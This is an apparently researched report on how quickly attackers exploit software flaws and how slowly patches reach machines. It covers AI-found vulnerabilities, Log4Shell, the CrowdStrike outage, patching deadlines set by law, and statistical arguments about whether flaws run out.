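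| Period | Typical time from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

xm4ch1ne calls these figures medians, while Google Cloud calls the latest one a mean. The difference matters because a few zero-days that attackers used for months could pull a mean far below zero without moving the median much.

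AI probably did not cause most of this decline. Fifty-eight days of the 70-day drop had occurred by 2023, when language models were still poor at writing exploits. Attackers had other ways to speed up, including sharing exploit code and focusing on products that many companies expose to the internet.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from the publication of a flaw's CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck uses the CVE's publication date as a rough estimate of when defenders learn of the flaw. Its figures are much larger than Mandiant's, partly because they include flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication.

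The counts behind the medians suggest a more complicated change:

| Time from CVE to first evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

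In both periods, about 38% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. The median fell from 120 days to 80 mainly because a smaller share of the exploited flaws were more than two years old. The drop gives little reason for alarm to a company that installs every patch within a month, though the old median should not have reassured it either.

The row for 1 to 31 days shows almost as many newly exploited flaws in half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Exploits built from patches would appear in this row. The row for zero-days and same-day exploitation shows no such increase. According to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*, its share was also 23.6% in 2024, so the 2025 figure may just have been unusually high.

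Delays in assigning CVEs can make those two rows hard to tell apart. Craig-Wood says GitHub used to assign CVEs within two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August. If a project releases a patch and its CVE appears three weeks later, an attack in the second week counts as exploitation before publication. It looks like a zero-day even though users could already have installed the fix.

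#### Flaws that attackers ignore

Mandiant's and VulnCheck's averages both leave out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority, so either average can fall when attackers exploit fewer flaws and rise when they exploit more.

Suppose in one year attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 new flaws, 10 of them after 10 days and 10 after 110 days. The mean time to exploit is 60 days. The next year, attackers lose interest in the slower group. The mean drops to 10 days, although no attack comes sooner and attackers exploit half as many flaws. In a third year, they exploit the original 20 again, plus 40 minor flaws after 100 days each. The mean rises to about 87 days, although defenders face three times as many exploited flaws as in the first year.

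A surge in newly published flaws can also lower the average. If attackers have more new flaws to choose from, the typical flaw they exploit will be younger, even if they take as long as ever to exploit each one. VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, but only 10% more newly exploited flaws.

The share of all new flaws that attackers exploit within a fixed time is a more informative measure. Roughly 200 flaws showed evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which VulnCheck considers in line with 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in that period, so attackers exploited around 0.6% of them within a month of publication. That share is lower than in 2025 because there were more CVEs, but defenders still had about 200 flaws to deal with urgently and had to pick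 them out of a longer list.

Both the averages and the shares depend on which organizations are looking for attacks. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that specialize in the website software WordPress, were the first to report 90 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 against its decoy machines, but only 12 of those 61 were in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Evidence can also surface long after an attack, so the counts for 2026 will probably rise.

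Google's data run two months longer and suggest a faster increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, summarizes Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the full year would bring about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. The group attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting selected high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of zero-days.

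#### The search for zero-days

Google's earlier counts also show no clear increase in exploited zero-days through 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These totals include only detected zero-days, and an attacker who uses one sparingly may avoid detection for years.

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). One exploit doesn't establish a trend, but it confirms that attackers have begun to use models in the first race, where defenders have so far published far more results.

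### Reports from the autumn

VulnCheck's figures stop in June. Reports from the autumn describe a sharper increase in attacks, but most of these reports don't separate attacks that used new flaws from those that used old flaws or stolen passwords.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to other models from illicit resellers. The center said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

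Resold access weakens the vetting that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on. A company can check a customer's identity, but the person typing the prompts may be someone else. Open models have no vetting, because anyone can download and run them.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or less than 7 a day. Many of the breaches apparently involved AI, but the regulator's count doesn't show how many. Attacks may also have risen less than reports, because several companies might report the same breach at a shared supplier.

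On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026), but a warning about targets does not show how often the attackers got in.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its latest results on what the strongest models could do in an attack on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attack and defense. The institute had hardened this one and not deliberately planted any way to break in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run that finished, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

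The institute's test conditions favored the attacker in three ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the models did not refuse. Nobody was defending the network, so a noisy attack carried no risk of discovery. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended. The test therefore does not measure how often the same models would succeed against a company whose staff notice an intruder and shut off the affected machines.

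Even with those advantages, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model the institute had seen beat its small, weakly defended network, and that happened only in April. At $168 per attempt, an attacker can afford to fail often. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

So far, the flaws that AI has found for defenders have not been especially useful to attackers. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was about 1.4% of the number of new CVEs. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442. But the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws published years earlier, while most of the 442 have been public for only a few months. In a broader group of 1,061 flaws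 found with AI, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall 1.4%.

Garrity takes the low numbers as a sign that companies exaggerated the danger. The numbers could also be low because disclosure worked, since Anthropic tells maintainers about flaws before it publishes the details. They leave out flaws that attackers find with their own models, because nobody credits those to an AI company.

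The National Cyber Security Centre said in its assessment that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. This fits the finding that the methods were not new, since defenders already know how to stop old methods. But many organizations don't follow good practice, and faster attacks leave them less time to catch up. A company that took two weeks to install an important patch might once have finished before anyone attacked, but in the PaperCut campaign it would have been ten days late.

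## Getting fixes onto the world's machines

Most organizations take far more than two weeks to finish installing an important patch. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organizations have the most reason to fix. The median time to patch one of these flaws completely rose from 32 days in the previous edition to 43 days in the 2026 edition, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The 13,000 organizations studied completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024.

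Organizations closed more cases within four weeks than they had the year before, but more also stayed open. Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records that count each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the number of such cases grew from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year, and that the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. By those figures, organizations closed about 343 million cases within four weeks, up from 216 million the year before, while the number still open rose from about 80 million to 184 million.

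Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detecting a case to closing it, which is hard to reconcile with Verizon's 43. He doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps his median covers single machines and leaves out cases that are still open, while Verizon counts the days until an organization has patched its last machine.

### Phones, routers and hospital scanners

A fix for an Android phone often starts with the developers of the Linux kernel, which Android uses. Google merges the fix into a shared Android kernel, and the phone's manufacturer builds it into new firmware. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tracked 17 serious Linux flaws along this route. In the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel 9 or Pixel 10 during the study, it took a median of 181 days. The true delay is longer, because that median leaves out fixes that had not yet arrived. Fixes that reached the shared kernel took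 a median of 21.5 days to get there, which suggests that much of the delay came later.

Google makes the Pixel itself, but other manufacturers release updates on quite different schedules, which also vary by region. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) found this in 567,000 update records. More than 40% of Android phones, over a billion, run versions so old that Google no longer makes system security fixes for them, according to *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026). Google's malware scanner still works on most of these phones, but their system flaws remain unfixed.

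Routers and cameras are worse off. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (2026), Hui Jun Tay of Arizona State University and colleagues ran 54 published exploits against the firmware of 566 models and found 422 working combinations of exploit and model that nobody had disclosed. On 181 models an exploit worked even against the newest firmware, and a scan found more than a million such devices on the internet. Their owners have no patch to install and probably no warning. Many of the models are no longer supported, but people keep network equipment for six to ten years, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*.

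Medical equipment can stay in service for 10 to 20 years, and technicians have to update some older devices in person (Battelle's *The Long Shadow of Old Tech*). In a 2026 survey of 551 health professionals in the US, the UK and Germany (24x7), 44% of healthcare organizations reported using devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities, and 28% used devices past the end of support (Business Wire). RunSafe Security, which ran the survey, sells protection for such devices. Hospitals have a practical reason to keep unsupported devices, because a manufacturer may end support for an MRI machine long before doctors need a new one (Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain*).

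Patching these machines can interrupt care. Fortune (2020) describes a hospital where a worm called Conficker, first seen in 2008, infected imaging equipment. Staff had to take the machines offline, patch them and bring them back one at a time, which took a week.

### Log4Shell: one library in thousands of products

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events such as failed logins. From 2013 it had a feature that treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. For example, an attacker could type such an instruction into the username box of a login page. When the program logged the failed login, Log4j would contact the attacker's server, and the program would run whatever code the server sent back.

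An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, later called Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021. A fixed version was out by 10 December, about when the flaw became widely known. Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from 1 December.

The Log4j developers fixed their library in just over two weeks, but hardly anyone installs Log4j directly, because it comes inside other software. Google's engineers counted more than 17,000 packages in the main public collection of Java code that depended on the vulnerable part, usually through several layers of other packages.

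Suppose a hospital runs a scheduling program that contains a reporting tool, which contains a search engine, which contains the Log4j library. The search engine's developers have to adopt the fixed version of Log4j, test their product and release it. Then the makers of the reporting tool do the same, followed by the makers of the scheduling program, and the hospital installs the result. If each of the four takes two weeks, the hospital waits eight weeks for a fix that existed on the first day. A supplier can sometimes shorten the wait by replacing the library directly. The hospital can't start responding unless it knows that its scheduling program contains Log4j.

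The first fix was also incomplete. The Log4j developers released three more versions by the end of December, so the operators who had reacted fastest had to patch again, some of them three times. A US government review board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on Log4j. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Most library flaws get a slower response. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) covers 1,285 vulnerabilities in libraries from the Apache Software Foundation, which also hosts Log4j, and finds a median of 99 days between public disclosure and a fixed release.

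Language models are now finding flaws in old versions of open-source software. Chainguard, a company that sells maintained versions of such software, has collected more than 40,000 AI findings since June 2026 and chose about 50 to disclose first. In all 50, the developers had already fixed the flaw in the current version, sometimes years ago, but nobody had filed a CVE. Scanners that look for known CVEs therefore miss these flaws, and the old versions keep running. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard's account in The Hacker News, adds that projects usually refuse to patch versions they have abandoned and tell people to upgrade. Chainguard is publishing separate patches for people who can't upgrade.

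### Repairing machines that belong to other people

People have long been tempted to patch computers without asking their owners. On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 26 days earlier. A week later, a second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

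Welchia repaired machines faster than any company's staff could have. But each copy also probed huge numbers of addresses for new machines, and the traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in and used most of the capacity of the network shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Nobody had agreed to the repair or tested it on those networks, and the worm's author had no way to correct it after releasing it.

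Owners consent to automatic updates in advance. Chrome has downloaded its updates silently since 2008 and applies them when the user restarts the browser. Google controls all the code it ships, and a faulty browser rarely stops the rest of the computer from working, so most people have little reason to object.

Even here, the last step, waiting for the user to restart the browser, is slow. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days for an urgent flaw, and the wait for a restart can add a lot to the risk. The company is trying to replace parts of the browser while it runs. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no window is open.

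Google is also shortening the wait between when a fix appears in Chrome's public code and when it is released. On 8 September 2026, Chrome moved from a new version every four weeks to one every two (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). Google was already releasing security updates weekly and testing two a week. Companies that can't keep up can use a slower channel.

In 2021 the FBI removed malicious files from other people's computers, this time with a court's permission. Microsoft had released patches on 2 March for four flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server software. The attackers had left web shells, which are small files that accept commands over the internet, on many servers. The patches closed the flaws but did not remove existing web shells, and weeks later hundreds of US servers still had one.

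A federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to act without first telling the servers' owners. Agents sent commands through the web shells, copying each shell as evidence and then making the server delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, and the FBI tried to notify the owners by email.

The agents did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so an attacker could have broken in again the same way. Deleting one file at a known location is fairly safe, whereas a patch can stop a company's email. The FBI also needed a warrant. Since 2016, US court rules have let a single judge issue one for hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, but the FBI's warrant did not cover servers abroad. The agents got it almost six weeks after the patches were released.

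### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike had permission to update its customers' computers and could do so quickly. Customers pay the company to watch their computers for signs of attack. It sends them small files of detection rules, often several times a day, so that its software can recognize new methods of attack. That software runs partly in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer.

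On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that used 21 values, but the software on the machines supplied only 20. When the software looked for the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had never mattered before because earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value. The program that checked new files missed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the machines crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to go to each one and delete the bad file by hand.

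CrowdStrike had been more careful with new versions of its software, which customers could delay. It sent rule files to everyone at once because they were supposed to be quick and harmless. It has since begun sending them out in stages.

In a staged rollout, a supplier updates a small share of machines, waits, and updates the rest if nothing breaks. Google (2026) released Chrome 153 for Android first "to a small percentage of users" and then to everyone else over the following days. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, the outage would have disabled about 85,000 computers.

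Staging leaves most machines waiting longer for protection. Suppose one update in 1,000 disables every machine that installs it for 48 hours, and a successful attack results in 480 lost hours of work. Sending the update to 1% of machines first, and to the rest six hours later, saves each waiting machine 48/1,000 of an hour on average. The average loss from the delay is 480 hours times the chance of a successful attack on the machine in those six hours. The saving and the loss are equal when that chance is 1 in 10,000. For an ordinary office computer and a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, the risk is probably lower than that, so waiting makes sense. A server exposed to the internet during a campaign like the one against PaperCut may well face a higher risk.

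Rolling back to the previous version limits the damage only if the machine can still start. Many Android phones therefore keep two copies of the system and fall back on the old one if the new one fails. But rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw, and by then attackers can study the patch.

### Why operators test first

Suppliers can't test every combination of programs their customers run. Before a company installs a patch on an important server, its staff usually try it on a copy, check that the programs they depend on still work, and schedule a restart for a quiet hour. They have to weigh certain downtime against a possible attack. The same trade-off applied to the machines in DARPA's 2016 final, which mostly lost points by patching.

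Outages in November 2026 gave operators a new reason for caution. Within a week, Microsoft Outlook failed for users in more than 70 countries, the US aviation authority halted flights nationwide, and customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts. According to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026), the companies and agencies gave ordinary explanations, such as a network upgrade or a software release.

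*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency, which had lost a classified network, traced failures to hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also blames such patches for some of the outages. Specialists quoted by Reuters said only that the outages "may be linked" to the pace of security changes (Kitson, 2026, *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*). The link is plausible for some of the failures, but nobody outside the organizations can say how many until they publish what went wrong.

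If AI also wrote some of the patches, operators would have to worry about the patches themselves. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password-manager company, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't accidentally change anything else in the program. Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that more than half of the patches did not fully fix the flaw. Some also changed how the program behaved.

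Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws, but six hard cases can't support a conclusion that broad. They also gave the models information of varying accuracy and completeness, and a developer with a good bug report might get better patches. In Team Atlanta's tests, about a fifth of the best agent's patches were wrong. Still, the error rate in either study is too high for an operator to install AI-written patches untested. A patch that leaves the flaw open is in one way worse than no patch, because the operator stops worrying about the flaw. Neither rate shows how often AI-written patches create new vulnerabilities rather than leave the old one partly open.

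### What AI does without approval

At Google, models now write candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. One agent proposes several patches, another criticizes them, and others write tests, all before a developer looks at the result. Software also rates the severity of each reported bug and assigns it to a developer, who can overrule the rating. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

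A developer still reviews each fix, and an ordinary updater without any AI then delivers the new version to users. Google is also beginning to update Chrome's 2,300 outside components automatically, with checks for suspicious changes. This would remove one of the delays that made Log4Shell so slow to clear up.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's repair tools likewise leave the decision about a patch to a person. Abbasi argues that organizations should instead let automatic systems repair a machine once they have confirmed that it has the flaw. He thinks human triage and approval can't get any faster, since another three years of new tools and official pressure have not made organizations patch faster. Qualys sells a product of this kind, but its data support his complaint about slow patching. The data don't show how often automatic repairs would break something, which most operators would want to know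 first.

### Protecting a machine before its patch

Operators who need time to test a fix can often block attacks in the meantime. After Log4Shell became public, many set their firewalls to reject any request containing the text that triggers a lookup. This took minutes and required no change to the vulnerable program. Attackers soon disguised the text so that firewalls did not recognize it but Log4j still did, and defenders had to keep rewriting the rules.

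Another stopgap was to switch off the lookup feature in Log4j's settings. The developers recommended this at first, then found that some programs remained vulnerable. Such measures can reduce exposure, but an operator may not learn that one has failed until an attacker gets through.

Isolation depends less on knowing the exact attack. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate part of its network, where it can send images to one server and reach nothing else. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to get onto that part of the network before exploiting it. In *Medical Device Defence*, Allani argues that hospitals often skip even this. Allani says they file an exception for a device they can't patch and leave it connected as before, without setting a date to review it. His argument is about who is responsible, and he doesn't say how many hospitals do this.

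Suppliers can also send out temporary protection. Since September 2021, Exchange servers have been able to check with Microsoft every hour for emergency measures, such as a rule that blocks a dangerous kind of web request, and apply them automatically unless an administrator turns this off. CrowdStrike's rule files serve a similar purpose, so temporary protection needs testing too.

### Deadlines set by law

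The US government has tried to speed up its own agencies by telling them which patches can wait. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack. The directive ranks each flaw by four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
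- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would it give the attacker control of the system?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, according to Paubox, and some can wait for the next regular upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

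Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, so no results exist yet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The 2021 directive that this one replaces did not penalize agencies for missing its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

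Cloud companies that serve the government risk more, because FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies them, will revoke the certification of any that do not follow its corresponding rules by 7 March 2027. These rules let a company block access to a flaw, or make attacks on it impossible to automate, instead of installing a full fix right away.

The directive's ranking conflicts with Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ*, which advises installing every update at once, whether or not anyone is known to have exploited the flaws it fixes. Google reasons that defenders never see all the attacks, and that a patch makes new ones easier. Both policies can be right, because a Chrome update disrupts a company very little, while a server patch may take a weekend. Ranking server patches is therefore worth the risk of occasionally guessing wrong.

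Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. They must also tell affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, and fines for violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

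Reporting doesn't repair anything, but it could alert users to an attack while they can still disconnect a device. The law's stronger provisions start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, in most cases, supply security updates for at least five years. Updates will have to install automatically by default where that is suitable. A company that fixes a flaw in an open-source component will also have to share the fix with the maintainer, which might slightly reduce the backlog that AI findings have created.

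Manufacturers will also have to state at the time of sale when support ends. Few buyers can find this out today. Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán checked 34,187 product pages for *Missing, Present and Conflicting*. They found update periods for up to 92% of devices at Dutch retailers, which a regulator was monitoring, but for fewer than 1% on Amazon's EU sites and none on Temu.

The five-year minimum is shorter than the six to ten years that people keep a router. The update duties generally don't apply to products sold before December 2027, and medical devices fall under separate EU rules. The million vulnerable routers and cameras that Tay's team found will probably stay vulnerable until their owners throw them out.

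## Whether defenders gain in the long run, and whether the result holds beyond software

Slow installation of security patches would matter less if programs eventually ran out of flaws. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding and fixing flaws brings software closer to that point.

### Do flaws run out?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper that circulated in 2004 and appeared in a journal in 2005, doubted that it did. He imagined a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows of. If the researcher reports it, the developers release a patch, and attackers go after machines that are slow to install it. If the researcher keeps quiet, attacks happen only if an attacker finds the same flaw. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

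chance that an attacker finds the flaw × (damage in secret + damage after publication) > damage after publication

If attackers would do half as much damage in secret as after publication, that chance has to be above two-thirds.

Rescorla then looked for signs that the supply of flaws shrinks. If it does, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. He saw no clear decline in four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000. He also analyzed 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated any decline, and even then people took about two and a half years to find half the flaws. With a supply that large, an attacker is unlikely to come across the flaw a defender has just fixed, so the patch mostly helps attackers. Rescorla admitted that his data were poor. He concluded only that nobody had shown bug hunting to be worthwhile, and added that automatic patching would strengthen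 the case for it.

Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that people who look for bugs tend to find the same ones. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question.

Ozment answered with cleaner data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* in 2005. He took an early version of OpenBSD, whose developers hunt hard for flaws, and traced each flaw to the change that had introduced it. People found 39 of that version's flaws in 30 months. Two statistical models that fit the pace of discovery gave estimates of about 4 and about 11 flaws remaining. With more data, Ozment later found that the pace began to fall later and fell more slowly than in his first analysis, but discovery in the old code did slow down.

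He also checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, so there was little time for a second person to report the same flaw.

Two studies in 2017 arrived at very different rates of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research institute RAND, drew on rare access to data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It is the source of the 5.7% figure, which is roughly the share of a given stockpile that other people had found and disclosed after a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. That works out at about 17% a year, three times the 5.7% figure, so the rate depends a lot on how one counts.

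*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) summarizes a study that Schneier wrote with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris. Of the more than 4,300 flaws in their data, at least two parties had independently found 15% to 20% within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days. Many people search Android and Chrome for flaws, whereas the RAND exploits were probably harder to stumble on because skilled people had built and kept them. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody.

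A high rediscovery rate makes it riskier to keep flaws secret, but it also makes fixing them more worthwhile, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. The rate also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If two teams search a program independently and find 100 flaws each, the program probably has about 200 in total if 50 of their finds overlap, and about 2,000 if only 5 do. This estimate fails if the teams use similar tools, since they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

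Anthropic's ledger shows that overlap can be misleading. It listed 1,654 duplicates by November, up from the 2 Garrity had counted in late August, because Anthropic had since discovered that many of its reports described the same bugs. The increase doesn't show that the company's models were running out of new flaws to find, and the duplicates don't show what outsiders had found.

The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of rediscovery. If all 18 were among the 202 entries then marked as fixed, others had found about 9% of those flaws before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic had held some findings for months, and reporting them sooner would have lowered the share.

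### What Mozilla concluded

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most confident case that defenders could soon find every flaw, arguing that "the defects are finite." Mozilla's engineers wrote it after using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

The engineers' first reason was that they had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and the model could not. Attackers used to benefit from the gap between experts and automated tools, because they could pay experts for months to find one flaw the tools had missed. The second reason was that the engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. They think this will also be true of the flaws future models find, because Firefox was designed in separate parts that people can understand.

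Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

The audit is weaker evidence about how many flaws remain. Two releases earlier, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. That search turned out to be far from complete, and the search with Mythos Preview could too. If a later search with a stronger model and a different method found almost nothing, that would be better evidence that few flaws remain.

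Results from the Linux kernel also suggest caution. Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped build Shellphish's machine for the 2016 contest, now works with students at Arizona State University. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), they found about 300 flaws in the kernel with older GPT models. A better workflow raised the count to about 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. The team could not write reports and proposed fixes as fast as it found flaws.

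Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote the article, still expects the discovery of vulnerabilities to peak once AI has worked through the software of the past 30 years. He concedes that this may be misplaced optimism.

The surge in published flaws can't show whether the supply is limited, because discovery would rise at first either way. In November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a claim that 3% of all "critical" flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in 2026, but perhaps not all of it.

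### How many flaws have to go

Defenders can make an attacker's search fail without fixing every flaw. Suppose they have fixed a share *f* of all the flaws a program ever had, and an attacker finds *k* of those flaws at random. The attacker fails only if defenders have already fixed all *k*, which has a probability of about *f*ᵏ.

| Share fixed | Attacker finds 1 | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 100 |
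|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last few fixes reduce an attacker's chance of success the most. An attacker who finds ten flaws still has a 65% chance of success when defenders have fixed 90% of all flaws. Going from 90% to 99% takes only a tenth as many fixes as the first 90% did, and cuts that chance to 10%. This might be one reason years of bug hunting can seem to achieve nothing, because a determined attacker still usually finds a way in until defenders have fixed nearly everything.

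The table also shows that if better models let attackers find ten times as many flaws, defenders have to cut the unfixed share to about a tenth to stay as safe as before.

Layered defenses, such as a browser's sandbox, make the defender's task easier. Suppose an attacker needs one flaw in the code that displays web pages and another in the sandbox, and finds ten in each. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in each layer, the attacker has about a 42% chance of having a working flaw in both. If they have fixed 99%, the chance falls to just under 1%.

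Real programs differ from this model in several ways, one of which is that developers keep adding code. Suppose new code brings 50 flaws a year into a program, and a yearly audit finds and fixes 80% of all the flaws present. The number left after each audit settles at 12 or 13 instead of falling to zero. If developers use AI to write five times as much code of the same quality, it settles at about 62. Developers can keep many of these flaws from reaching users by auditing code before release, as OpenSSL's maintainers have begun to do. Mozilla's engineers warn that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws might become harder to find as well as more numerous.

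Unpatched machines are a bigger problem, because a fix protects only the machines that have installed it. A computer without the latest patches has older flaws that an attacker doesn't need to search for. Suppose 30% of machines are unpatched and an attacker can break into any of them. If defenders have fixed 99% of the flaws in the newest version and the attacker finds ten flaws, each of which may already be fixed, a machine picked at random is safe 63% of the time. Fixing 99.9% of flaws would raise that only to 69%, but updating all the unpatched machines would raise it to 90%.

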